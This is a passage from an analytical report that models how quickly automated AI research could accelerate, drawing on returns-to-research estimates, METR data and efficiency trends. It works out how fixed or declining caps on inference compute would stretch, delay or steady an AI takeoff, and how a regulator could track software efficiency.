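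In the middle of these ranges, most of the speed comes from the sudden increase in research labour, and less from the feedback loop. With r at 1.2 and Forethought's median allowance for duplication and limited experiments, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last. Because r falls along the way, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or just under two of the eleven factors of ten in the median case, and progress then begins to slow. The extreme results require both a high r and a distant limit.

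Davidson and Houlden tested how two changes to the model affect the result. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model hardly altered it. Letting AI speed up research gradually over five years before full automation raised the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%, though they also assumed a higher r and a more distant limit in that version. They describe the model as a rough calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. It also assumes that nobody pauses to check new systems for safety. Such pauses would slow the loop without changing r.

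### Efficiency and the share of tasks automated

In all the models so far, a large enough number of less capable researchers can replace a more capable one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore keeps efficiency separate from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

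Each has its own version of r. The efficiency returns are

r_E = λη / β

where η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the general level of AI technology rises by 1%. The capability returns are

r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

where μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks for the same 1% rise. σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another, and Tadepalli assumes that it lies between 0 and 1. An explosion requires both r_E and r_C to be above 1, and the smaller of them determines how progress changes in the long run.

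The share of research tasks that AI can do limits how much extra AI labour can raise research output. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half of all research tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise output to only about six times that of the human team alone, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times. If extra work on one task could not make up for any shortage on another (σ = 0), the ceilings would be only twofold and tenfold. Even ten million AI researchers, the central estimate under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, could not exceed these ceilings. No one has measured σ directly, so the true ceilings are uncertain.

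For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates. He gives half the weight to the fall in the cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After adjusting for better hardware, that cost fell about 3.2-fold a year. The other three estimates concern training. One of them excludes gains that appear only in large models and is about a tenth of the others. The weighted average gives the r_E of 1.07 in the table above.

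Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He then estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. The resulting r_C is 3.45. This estimate depends on limited data about long tasks, because only 15 tasks in his main sample took people more than four hours. A cut-off that includes shorter tasks would lower r_C to about 1.4, still above 1.

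Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges of his inputs. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%, but both were above 1 in only 49%. In another 37%, AI learned to do enough new tasks but did not become efficient fast enough. The opposite happened in 7%, and neither return was above 1 in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different figure. The evidence describes past AI development, and some of it covers different periods. For example, his growth rate for staff starts in late 2022, while the one for running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025. The model leaves out experimental compute and the possibility that AI automates research completely.

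Tadepalli's finding that the condition on efficiency returns is harder to meet than the one on capability returns is more reliable. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. When he sorted the draws by the speed of efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use current data to ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They divide the loop into three links: more research produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce a higher score, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1.

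They set the first link at exactly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the second, they estimate from past models that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. They have almost no direct evidence on the third, so they calculate how strong it would need to be, and find that each additional point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

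To see whether AI meets this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of this period, and that Anthropic's staff were right when they reported in a later survey that they had become four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to meet the threshold.

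Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold gain is probably too high, and a lower gain would make the loop weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. The pace of algorithmic progress matters even more. The threefold figure covers pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. With that figure and no other changes, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%.

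Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of research effort may also be out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate leaves out this growth because the share itself is unknown and was probably still small. Including it would raise the threshold, unless algorithms had also begun to improve faster.

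METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which may seem to contradict the conclusion that the loop is too weak. METR used Anthropic's own version of the same index and compared progress since October 2025 with progress in the period from March 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that including models from other developers reduces the measured speed-up to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

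The two results are compatible because METR measured how fast the models are improving, while Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether improvement would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Suppose new coding agents double a company's research effort once and then stop getting better at research. With λ at 0.6, software progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast, then gradually slows as ideas become harder to find. METR would detect a speed-up even though the loop could not sustain itself. Conversely, with r at 1.2 in the first table, the loop sustains itself, but the second doubling is only 7% shorter than the first.

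METR's result is therefore better evidence about the initial speed-up in Forethought's model than about r. If software normally provides half of all progress and hardware's contribution has not changed, doubling the overall pace means software must improve three times as fast. This threefold speed-up is already within Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for full automation, although people still direct the work at Anthropic. To estimate r from the same data, METR would also need to know how quickly Anthropic's total research effort grew, including the work of its AI agents.

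## Does a fixed cap stretch the takeoff or postpone it?

A fixed cap can both stretch the takeoff and postpone it, and the balance depends on what starts the takeoff. If it starts when AI becomes able to do research, a cap doesn't change the starting date but slows everything afterwards. If it starts when there are enough AI researchers, a cap postpones the start and also slows the takeoff, though usually by less. With typical values, cutting the computing power for AI researchers to a tenth makes the takeoff three to four times as long, but software progress still accelerates. These figures are new calculations from the published growth equation, not findings from a study of caps, so they depend on that equation's assumptions.

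### How a cut slows every doubling

When AI systems do all the research, software grows at the proportional rate

g = δ Z^λ A^(λ−β)

where Z is the FLOP/s available for AI researchers, A is the software level, λ is the duplication exponent and β is the idea-difficulty exponent. Suppose a cap divides Z by k, so that k = 10 means a tenfold cut. Because (Z/k)^λ equals Z^λ divided by k^λ, the growth rate falls by a factor of k^λ at every level of software.

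Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the method for turning growth rates into durations. Split the climb from one software level to another into many small gains, work out how long each gain takes, and add up the times. Under the cap, each gain takes k^λ times as long, so the whole climb does too:

T(capped) = k^λ × T(uncapped)

This result doesn't require β to be constant. The factor is k^λ whether ideas get harder to find gradually or all at once, provided that Z enters the equation only as Z^λ. In Forethought's simulation, returns fall as software improves, yet halving the initial speed still makes the whole explosion take twice as long.

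The returns to software research, r, do not depend on Z, so if each doubling took 7% less time than the previous one before the cap was imposed, the same is true afterwards. An explosion that would have happened without the cap therefore still happens, but more slowly.

| Cut in inference compute | Stretch if λ is 0.3 | Stretch if λ is 0.6 | Stretch if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
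| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 4.0 | 16 | 100 |

The result depends heavily on λ, which is poorly known. Forethought uses 0.6 for duplication alone, but its effective exponent on AI labour is 0.3 because it assumes that half of software progress depends on computing power for experiments. Its range for the effective exponent is 0.15 to 0.6, so a tenfold cut could make the takeoff 1.4 to 4 times as long.

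Chan and colleagues use a much higher λ of 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. In their example, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. A tenfold cut would multiply that time by 25, to about 36 years. But a λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is implausible for millions of AI systems working in parallel. Tadepalli and Ord both limit λ to 1 or less.

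Better estimates of r would not settle this, because the effect of a cap depends on λ itself. Most of the published work tries to measure r, and Tadepalli points out that λ can be estimated from growth data only in combination with the other exponents. A field with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 has the same r as one with λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, but a tenfold cut would slow the first fourfold and the second twofold.

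### A worked example

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. At onset, software is growing at a rate that would double it every two months. Growth then accelerates, so the first doubling takes slightly less than two months and the tenth takes about one. The ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 14.4 months in total.

A tenfold cut multiplies the time each doubling takes by 10^0.6, or 3.98. The first doubling takes 7.7 months and the tenth takes 4.1. All ten take 57 months, or about 4.8 years.

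The cap adds the most time to the early doublings, because they would take longest even without it. It adds 5.8 months to the first doubling but only 3.1 months to the tenth. If the most dangerous systems appear near the end, they still arrive in quick succession, though less quickly than they would without the cap.

### If ability starts the takeoff

Suppose the takeoff begins when a company trains a model that can do every part of AI research, and human researchers would have built this model on the same date with or without a cap. The cap then doesn't delay the takeoff, but the company starts with a tenth as many AI researchers as it would have had without the cap, so the full stretch of k^λ applies. In the worked example, which describes this case, the takeoff lasts 4.8 years rather than 1.2.

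This assumes that AI agents contribute almost nothing to research before the takeoff begins, which is already somewhat out of date. A cap that took agents away from today's laboratories would also slow the work leading up to the takeoff and so delay its start a little.

### If numbers start the takeoff

Now suppose the takeoff begins when the AI workforce reaches a certain size. That size is A × Z, so if Z is cut to a tenth, software has to become ten times better before the workforce is large enough.

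A tenfold software improvement takes 2.1 years if human researchers keep improving software threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for training algorithms. It takes one year at the tenfold yearly pace they cite for all software improvements combined, and two and a half years at Tadepalli's central estimate of how fast the efficiency of running models improves.

When the takeoff does start, the workforce is the same size as it would have been at an uncapped onset. But the researchers face harder problems, because people have already found the improvements that made the software ten times better. In the equation, Z is smaller by a factor of k and A is larger by the same factor:

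(Z/k)^λ × (kA)^(λ−β) = Z^λ A^(λ−β) × k^(−β)

The two k^λ terms cancel, so the cap stretches the takeoff by a factor of k^β. In the worked example, that factor is 10^0.5, or about 3.2, so ten doublings take 3.8 years after a delay of 2.1 years.

How much a fixed cap stretches the takeoff rather than postponing it depends on β. In the table, λ stays at 0.6 and each uncapped takeoff starts with software doubling every two months.

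| r | β | Ten doublings, uncapped | Tenfold cut, if ability starts the takeoff | Tenfold cut, if numbers start it (after a 2.1-year delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.9 years | 11.7 years | 16.5 years |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 years | 4.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 years | 2.2 years | 0.9 years |

The smaller β is, the closer the cap comes to only delaying the explosion. When ideas hardly get harder to find, starting later with better software slows the AI researchers very little. In the last row, the explosion comes after a wait of about two years and lasts 11 months instead of 7. This is a drawback of the cap, because a low β also produces the most extreme explosions.

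Each tenfold cut in computing power adds 2.1 years of delay. Two such cuts leave a hundredth of the original computing power and add 4.2 years.

In the worked example, software under the cap becomes a thousand times better than at the uncapped onset after 4.8 years if ability starts the takeoff, and after 4.9 years if numbers start it. The first 2.1 of those 4.9 years are delay. The dates are close because capped AI researchers would at first improve software about as fast as the human team, with a doubling roughly every eight months. The main difference is that people can only prepare for the new systems during a delay, whereas during a stretch they have the systems and more time to test each generation before the next one arrives.

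### A cap at present use

If a regulator set the cap at what companies already use, k would be 1. The equation already holds Z constant, so this cap would not stretch the takeoff or lower Forethought's estimates of how fast an explosion could go. If the cap did not cover experiments, the computing used for them could keep growing, and progress might be faster than in Forethought's model.

A freeze does slow progress, however, compared with a world where companies keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff during which computing power doubles every six months. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so hardware growth alone doubles research speed every year. Gan sets the length of the takeoff at 18 months, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

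Freezing research computing at its first-day level would lengthen Gan's takeoff to about 32 months. The first half of the climb in ability would take 24 months instead of 15, and the second half nearly 8 months instead of 3. The later stages slow the most proportionally because the missing chips would have helped most then. Gan's numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. His research computing also includes training and experiments, so freezing only inference would probably slow the takeoff less.

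Hardware growth matters even more if r is below 1, because it can sustain a pace that software alone could not. Suppose r is 0.8, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75. If inference compute doubled every six months, software would settle into a steady doubling about every six weeks. With inference frozen, each doubling would take 11% longer than the last.

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is closest to this case, since most estimates of the computing that laboratories now use for AI researchers are below it. The freeze would also last only as long as the rule. If companies kept buying chips at the rate in Gan's model, they would have 16 times as many after two years. Lifting the cap and using all of them for AI research would immediately make progress about five times as fast.

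### Human researchers keep working

The worked example overstates how much a tenfold cut slows progress at onset, because its simple equation counts only AI labour. The equation gives a software doubling time of 8.0 months, but human researchers improving software threefold a year would double it every 7.6 months without any AI, and the cap cannot make progress slower than that.

In Tadepalli's model, human and AI labour add together once AI can do a large enough share of research tasks. Suppose that people alone would double software in 7.6 months, and that people and AI together double it in two. With λ at 0.6, total research effort is then 9.2 times the human effort, so AI supplies 8.2 times as much labour as people do. A tenfold cut reduces AI labour to 0.82 times human labour, so total effort falls only about fivefold, from 9.2 to 1.82. The doubling time at onset rises from 2 months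 to 5.3, a factor of 2.6, compared with 4.0 if total effort had fallen tenfold.

Human researchers matter less as the takeoff continues, because each software improvement enlarges the AI workforce but not the human one. If their number stays the same, all ten doublings take 1.3 years without the cap and 4.7 years with it, or 3.7 times as long. Human research matters more under stricter caps. A hundredfold cut would make the takeoff about 11 times as long, compared with 16 times if AI worked alone.

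Human research therefore sets a minimum pace, but that minimum falls unless companies keep hiring. To keep improving software threefold a year with β at 0.5, they would have to grow their research staff about 2.5-fold each year, close to the recent rate at leading laboratories. Ten doublings would then take 6.3 years with no AI at all, but by the end a company that started with 4,000 researchers would need 1.3 million. With no hiring, the same ten doublings would take 56 years. The minimum pace is reliable for the first two or three years and much less so after that.

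Human labour also explains why a real cap would both stretch and delay the takeoff. Onset is the moment when AI labour exceeds human labour and becomes the main driver of software progress. Suppose that when AI first becomes able to do research, an uncapped company would have m times as much AI labour as human labour, and that a cap cuts this AI labour by a factor of k. If k is smaller than m, AI labour still exceeds human labour, so the cap only stretches the takeoff. If k is larger than m, the cap also delays onset, because software must improve by a factor of k/m before AI labour exceeds human labour.

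In the example, m is 8.2. After a tenfold cut, software must improve only 1.2-fold, which takes about six weeks. After a hundredfold cut, it must improve 12-fold, which takes 3.7 years if the human team stays the same size.

The value of m depends on how suddenly automation arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers once AI reaches expert level, if such AI takes no more compute to run than today's systems. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI can generate each day by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models produced in benchmark runs of up to eight hours. Since leading companies employ thousands of researchers, m would be in the thousands, and a tenfold cut would cause no delay.

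If AI labour instead grows gradually until it passes human labour, m is 1 at that point and the full delay applies. The share of research work that AI leads at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which looks more like fast but gradual growth than a sudden jump. If so, a cap would postpone the onset, though perhaps by less than 2.1 years, because AI's usefulness for research seems to be growing faster than threefold a year.

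A cut slows progress less if AI still can't do many research tasks, because much of its labour is already held up by work that people must do. If AI could do only half of the tasks, the same tenfold cut would slow progress at onset by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2.6, using Tadepalli's central value for how well work on one task replaces work on another.

### Slow corporations

Chan and colleagues write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of their speed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) puts rough numbers on a similar intuition, giving a check on the equation that doesn't rely on historical growth rates.

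One thought experiment compares three AI companies, each with 10 million H100-years of total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future leading laboratory, with 4,000 researchers and engineers who work for a year. SlowCorp has 800, none better than the median at a leading laboratory, who work for only a week. To keep the total the same, SlowCorp gets 50 times as many chips as NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the hundred best in the world, who work for 50 years.

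The time differences represent differences in thinking speed. A person who thinks 50 times more slowly gets about a week's thinking done in a year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He expects AutomatedCorp to be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's people and a fiftieth of its time, so it has 250 times less labour. If that makes progress ten times slower, the exponent on labour is 0.42, since 250^0.42 is about 10. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more labour than NormalCorp, and a 20-fold gain in speed implies an exponent of 0.38. With exponents like these, a tenfold cut stretches a takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, between Forethought's 2.0 and the worked example's 4.0. The companies' researchers also differ in quality,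 which probably accounts for some of the effect, so the exponent on the amount of labour alone may be lower.

A company under a cap could also choose between running fewer copies and running every copy more slowly. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that extra workers become less useful as a company grows. In their model, the pace of progress scales with the number of workers raised to an exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. AutomatedCorp could therefore give up nine tenths of its copies, keep the rest running at full speed, and lose only half its pace. Making every copy ten times slower would reduce its pace by more than half.

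The comparison works only if losing labour hurts about as much as gaining it helps. Laboratories are organised around their current staff and chips, so a sudden loss of people might hurt them far more than an equal gain would help. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this with growing wheat: a farm with a hundredth of the water would produce much less, but a hundred times more water would hardly help. They doubt this asymmetry is serious in AI research, because the field has adapted to a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and ask the same question. Unless human speed is special, gains and losses should look similar from either position.

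But that increase happened over more than a decade, which gave laboratories time to change how they worked. A laboratory that had always had little labour would have automated more of its routine experiments. Companies would also have time to reorganise if a cap were announced in advance, so the stretch would probably be smaller than after a sudden cut. All of these numbers are guesses about imaginary companies, so they support the general size of the effect but are too rough to distinguish a twofold stretch from a fourfold one.

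### Where the calculation could fail

The equation assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. The economist Phil Trammell disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that at any given time a laboratory can use only so many researchers productively, and that any beyond this limit add nothing. The limit depends on the laboratory's tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. If a laboratory has ten million AI researchers but can use only a million of them productively, a tenfold cut would not slow it down, but a larger cut would.

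The limit would rise as the tools improved. If it rose at least as fast as the AI workforce grew, the simple equation would hold. Otherwise, the surplus of AI researchers would keep growing, and a fixed cap would have less and less effect. Trammell expects a large one-off jump in the limit when machines replace people, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their work directly. He says almost nobody has measured the limit, and suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. That experiment would help in designing a cap, because it would show how much progress depends on the number of researchers, separately from how quickly ideas get harder to find.

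Some parts of the loop take time no matter how many researchers a company has, and Ord doubts that the time for one round can shrink towards zero. Suppose a round takes four months, with one month of research followed by three of training. If a cap makes the research four times slower, the round takes seven months, only 1.75 times as long. If rounds have a minimum length, Ord expects a period of increasing growth rates followed by fast but steady exponential growth. A cap on AI labour would slow the earlier period most, while research still takes up much of each round.

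Limits to how good software can become do not change the k^λ result, but they can make a delay more valuable. In Forethought's median case, r falls to 1 once software has improved by about 1.8 orders of magnitude. If a tenfold cut postpones the onset until software is ten times better, people will already have covered more than half of the range over which progress would have accelerated. With a hundredfold cut, they would have covered all of it. The takeoff would then begin with r below 1, so progress could still be fast but would slow down from the start. A fixed cap can prevent an explosion in this way only if the delay is long and r was only slightly above 1; otherwise it cannot.

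Finally, a cap may begin to bind only partway through the takeoff. Suppose that in the worked example a company would have moved chips from its customers to its AI researchers after the fifth doubling, giving the researchers ten times as much computing power. All ten doublings would take 10 months without a cap and 14.4 months with inference capped at its starting level. The first five would take 8.5 months either way, so a regulator watching the company would see no effect from the cap during that time. The last five would then take 6 months instead of 1.5, four times as long.

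## What happens as software does more with each operation?

A fixed cap allows more research each year, because better software gets more work out of the same operations. If efficiency triples every year, a cap that allows 1,000 researcher-equivalents today allows 3,000 after one year and 27,000 after three. To stop progress from accelerating, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, although by much less than software improves. If the returns to software research, r, are 1.2, the regulator would have to cut the cap by about a third for a tenfold gain in efficiency. But the regulator would have to measure that gain inside companies that keep it secret, and act before software improved much further.

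### More work from the same operations

More AI researchers can run under the same cap if better software reduces the model's active parameters or the number of tokens it needs to do a researcher's work. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 40% fewer parameters. A model that succeeds on its first attempt instead of its fifth needs fewer tokens. Tadepalli also counts an AI as more efficient if it does a task better with the same computation, such as by writing better code.

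Companies can also make models more efficient to run by training them more. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation can cut the computation needed to run a model by about a factor of ten. Under a cap on inference alone, a company could train a smaller model for much longer and then run ten times as many copies. Aguirre's separate limit of 10^27 FLOP, which includes training, would restrict this for the largest models.

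### How fast efficiency grows

The best-known early estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The computation needed to run a model matters more for an inference cap, and most of the evidence on that comes from prices.

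Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the price of running models on a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token. The price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. Part of this fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, neither of which adds research under a cap. With cheaper chips, a company could buy more operations per second, but it couldn't use them under the cap.

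To isolate the effect of software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of running these models close to the cost, so changes in profit margins matter less. They then divided out hardware improvements, which cut the cost of a given amount of computing by 30% a year. Their results for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and a set of competition mathematics problems are as follows.

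| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | Due to margins | Due to hardware | Due to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold |

The software gains are almost identical, even though the price for mathematics fell more than twice as fast. But the 90% intervals are wide, about 1.5 to 7 for science and 1.4 to 8 for mathematics. The estimates cover only models that beat earlier ones on price or score. Across all the downloadable models in the science data, there was no clear software gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed.

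A newer estimate is much higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. A score of 75% on the science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. The 13-fold fall includes the effects of hardware and margins. If those contributed as much as they did in the table, software accounts for roughly a four- to eightfold improvement a year.

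Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of ability level. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. AI researchers would probably use the newest models, whose prices fall fastest. But Roodman and Bye note that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability, so some of the early fall may just be that premium disappearing.

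Estimates that include all of training are also high. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed that the training computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. His figure includes better data and the later stages of training, which his 2024 estimate left out. He calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and statistical models often assume that all laboratories have equally good software at a given time. Some of the measured gain may come from innovations that help only at large scale.

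At the other extreme, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the quality-adjusted posted prices of 3,208 models fell only about twofold a year, including the effects of changes in hardware and margins. Zhu tracked token prices across the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach a particular score.

Threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate of the gains from software alone, but small differences in that rate compound quickly. A cap that allows 1,000 researcher-equivalents today would allow 8,000 after three years of twofold annual gains, and a million after three years of tenfold annual gains.

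Some hardware gains would also get past a cap, depending on what the cap counts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the rated computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links between chips leave less of the arithmetic capacity idle. Under a cap on rated capacity, a year of such gains would allow about 1.8 times as many AI researchers. These gains have a limit, because a chip that now does useful arithmetic at 20% of its rated speed can improve at most fivefold. They would make no difference under a cap on operations actually performed.

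### Better results take more operations

The best available results have become more expensive, even though a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The newest models are larger and reason for longer. In the paper's hypothetical example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times as much. Zhu also found that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

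A cap could therefore restrict the most capable AI more each year, while allowing more copies of older models. Since hardware became cheaper over the same period, the number of operations used to achieve a record score must have risen faster than the cost, by about 4- to 26-fold a year if margins stayed the same. If research followed this pattern, a company running 1,000 AI researchers could next year run about 3,000 of the same ability under the same cap, or only 40 to 230 at the new frontier. These figures depend on a few record-setting models for each benchmark.

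Holding the cost of a run constant roughly halves the yearly improvement in scores on the science test. It makes much less difference in software engineering and mathematics, where record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost. Those subjects resemble AI research more than a multiple-choice science test does, although the software engineering data include only 19 models. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to run scored about the same as a one-dollar model had three months earlier. A company limited to a tenth of the computation per answer might therefore be only a few months behind on such tasks.

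Companies under a cap would have to choose between a better model and more copies. Suppose a new model needs ten times as many operations per hour of work as the old one, so a company can run either 1,000 copies of the old model or 100 of the new one. If the duplication exponent, λ, is 0.6, ten times as many copies make progress only about four times as fast. The new model is the better choice if its judgement makes each result more than four times as valuable, provided that better judgement doesn't lead to duplicated work as extra copies do.

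Being able to do more kinds of task is less valuable under a cap, because it adds no AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, if a company has nine times as much AI labour as human labour, automating more tasks stops helping once AI can do 90% of them. After a tenfold cut in inference compute, the threshold falls to 47%.

A cap would therefore give companies a strong reason to focus their research on efficiency. This is an awkward side effect because, by Tadepalli's estimates, efficiency is the kind of progress the feedback loop most lacks.

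### A cap that keeps progress steady

Lowering the cap as software improves can turn an accelerating loop into steady growth. In the growth equation for a loop run by AI researchers,

g = δ Z^λ A^(λ−β)

the cap sets Z, the inference compute. For the growth rate g to stay constant, Z^λ has to fall as fast as A^(λ−β) rises with better software. Taking the λ-th root, and using r = λ/β, gives

Z ∝ A^−(1−1/r)

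The exponent contains r but not λ by itself. The reverse is true of a one-off cut, which slows the takeoff by an amount that depends on λ but not on r. The table shows the schedule for different values of r. In its last column, software doubles every two months, as in the earlier example.

| r | Change in the cap for each tenfold software gain | AI workforce after that gain | Change in the cap each year |
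|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | can rise 1.8-fold | 18 times as large | can rise 2.8-fold |
| 1 | none | 10 times | none |
| 1.2 | 1.5-fold cut | 6.8 times | 2-fold cut |
| 2 | 3.2-fold cut | 3.2 times | 8-fold cut |
| 3.6 | 5.3-fold cut | 1.9 times | 20-fold cut |

The workforce grows in every row because ideas get harder to find. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, a tenfold gain would require a cut of only 14%.

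Keeping the AI workforce at a constant size is far stricter. The cap must fall tenfold for every tenfold gain in software efficiency, whatever r is, and progress slows down. In the worked example, with r at 1.2 and β at 0.5, ten doublings take 14.4 months under a fixed cap at the starting level, 20 months under the steady schedule, and about 15 years with a constant workforce.

Steady growth can therefore still be fast. The schedule adds less than six months to the worked example, because with r at 1.2 the loop accelerates only gently. It makes much more difference if r is 2 with the same λ, where ten doublings would take 20 months under the schedule, compared with 8.4 months under a fixed cap. To get a slow takeoff, a regulator would also have to make a large cut at the start. In the worked example, a tenfold cut followed by the steady schedule gives 6.6 years, compared with 4.8 years for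 the tenfold cut alone. Human researchers would shorten these times somewhat, since the cap doesn't apply to their work.

### Could a regulator follow the schedule?

The agency in Aguirre's plan could lower its limits over time, but to follow this schedule it would need to know how much software had improved. Cunningham and colleagues list how fast efficiency grows inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns. Public prices cover only the models that companies choose to sell, and a company may use a better model for its own research for months before release.

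A regulator could instead require access to each company's best model, run it on a fixed set of research tasks and count the operations. The company would then have a reason to make its model look inefficient, because each measured gain would lower its cap. The choice of tasks would also matter. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills needed for AI research without improving much at anything else, which a general benchmark would miss.

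Zhu's estimate of how fast AI prices fall depends heavily on method. Following the same product over time, as statistical agencies usually do for software, gives a fall of about 10% a year, compared with the twofold fall after adjusting for quality. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of decline shifted by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original estimate of 0.73.

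Measurement errors have little effect on the schedule's cap when r is close to 1. Suppose software has improved tenfold but the regulator measures only a fivefold gain. The new cap would be 12% too high if r is 1.2 and 41% too high if r is 2. Under a constant-workforce rule, it would be twice as high as intended.

Errors in r itself do more damage. If the regulator assumes 1.2 and the true value is 2, each tenfold software gain still makes progress 1.6 times as fast, compared with twice as fast under a fixed cap. If it assumes 2 and the true value is 1.2, progress slows by a factor of 1.6 with each tenfold gain. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 allows either mistake and includes values at which the cap need not fall at all. The true value would also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software until that part nears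 its limit or other parts hold progress back. An estimate of r made during a spurt would be too high for the period after it.

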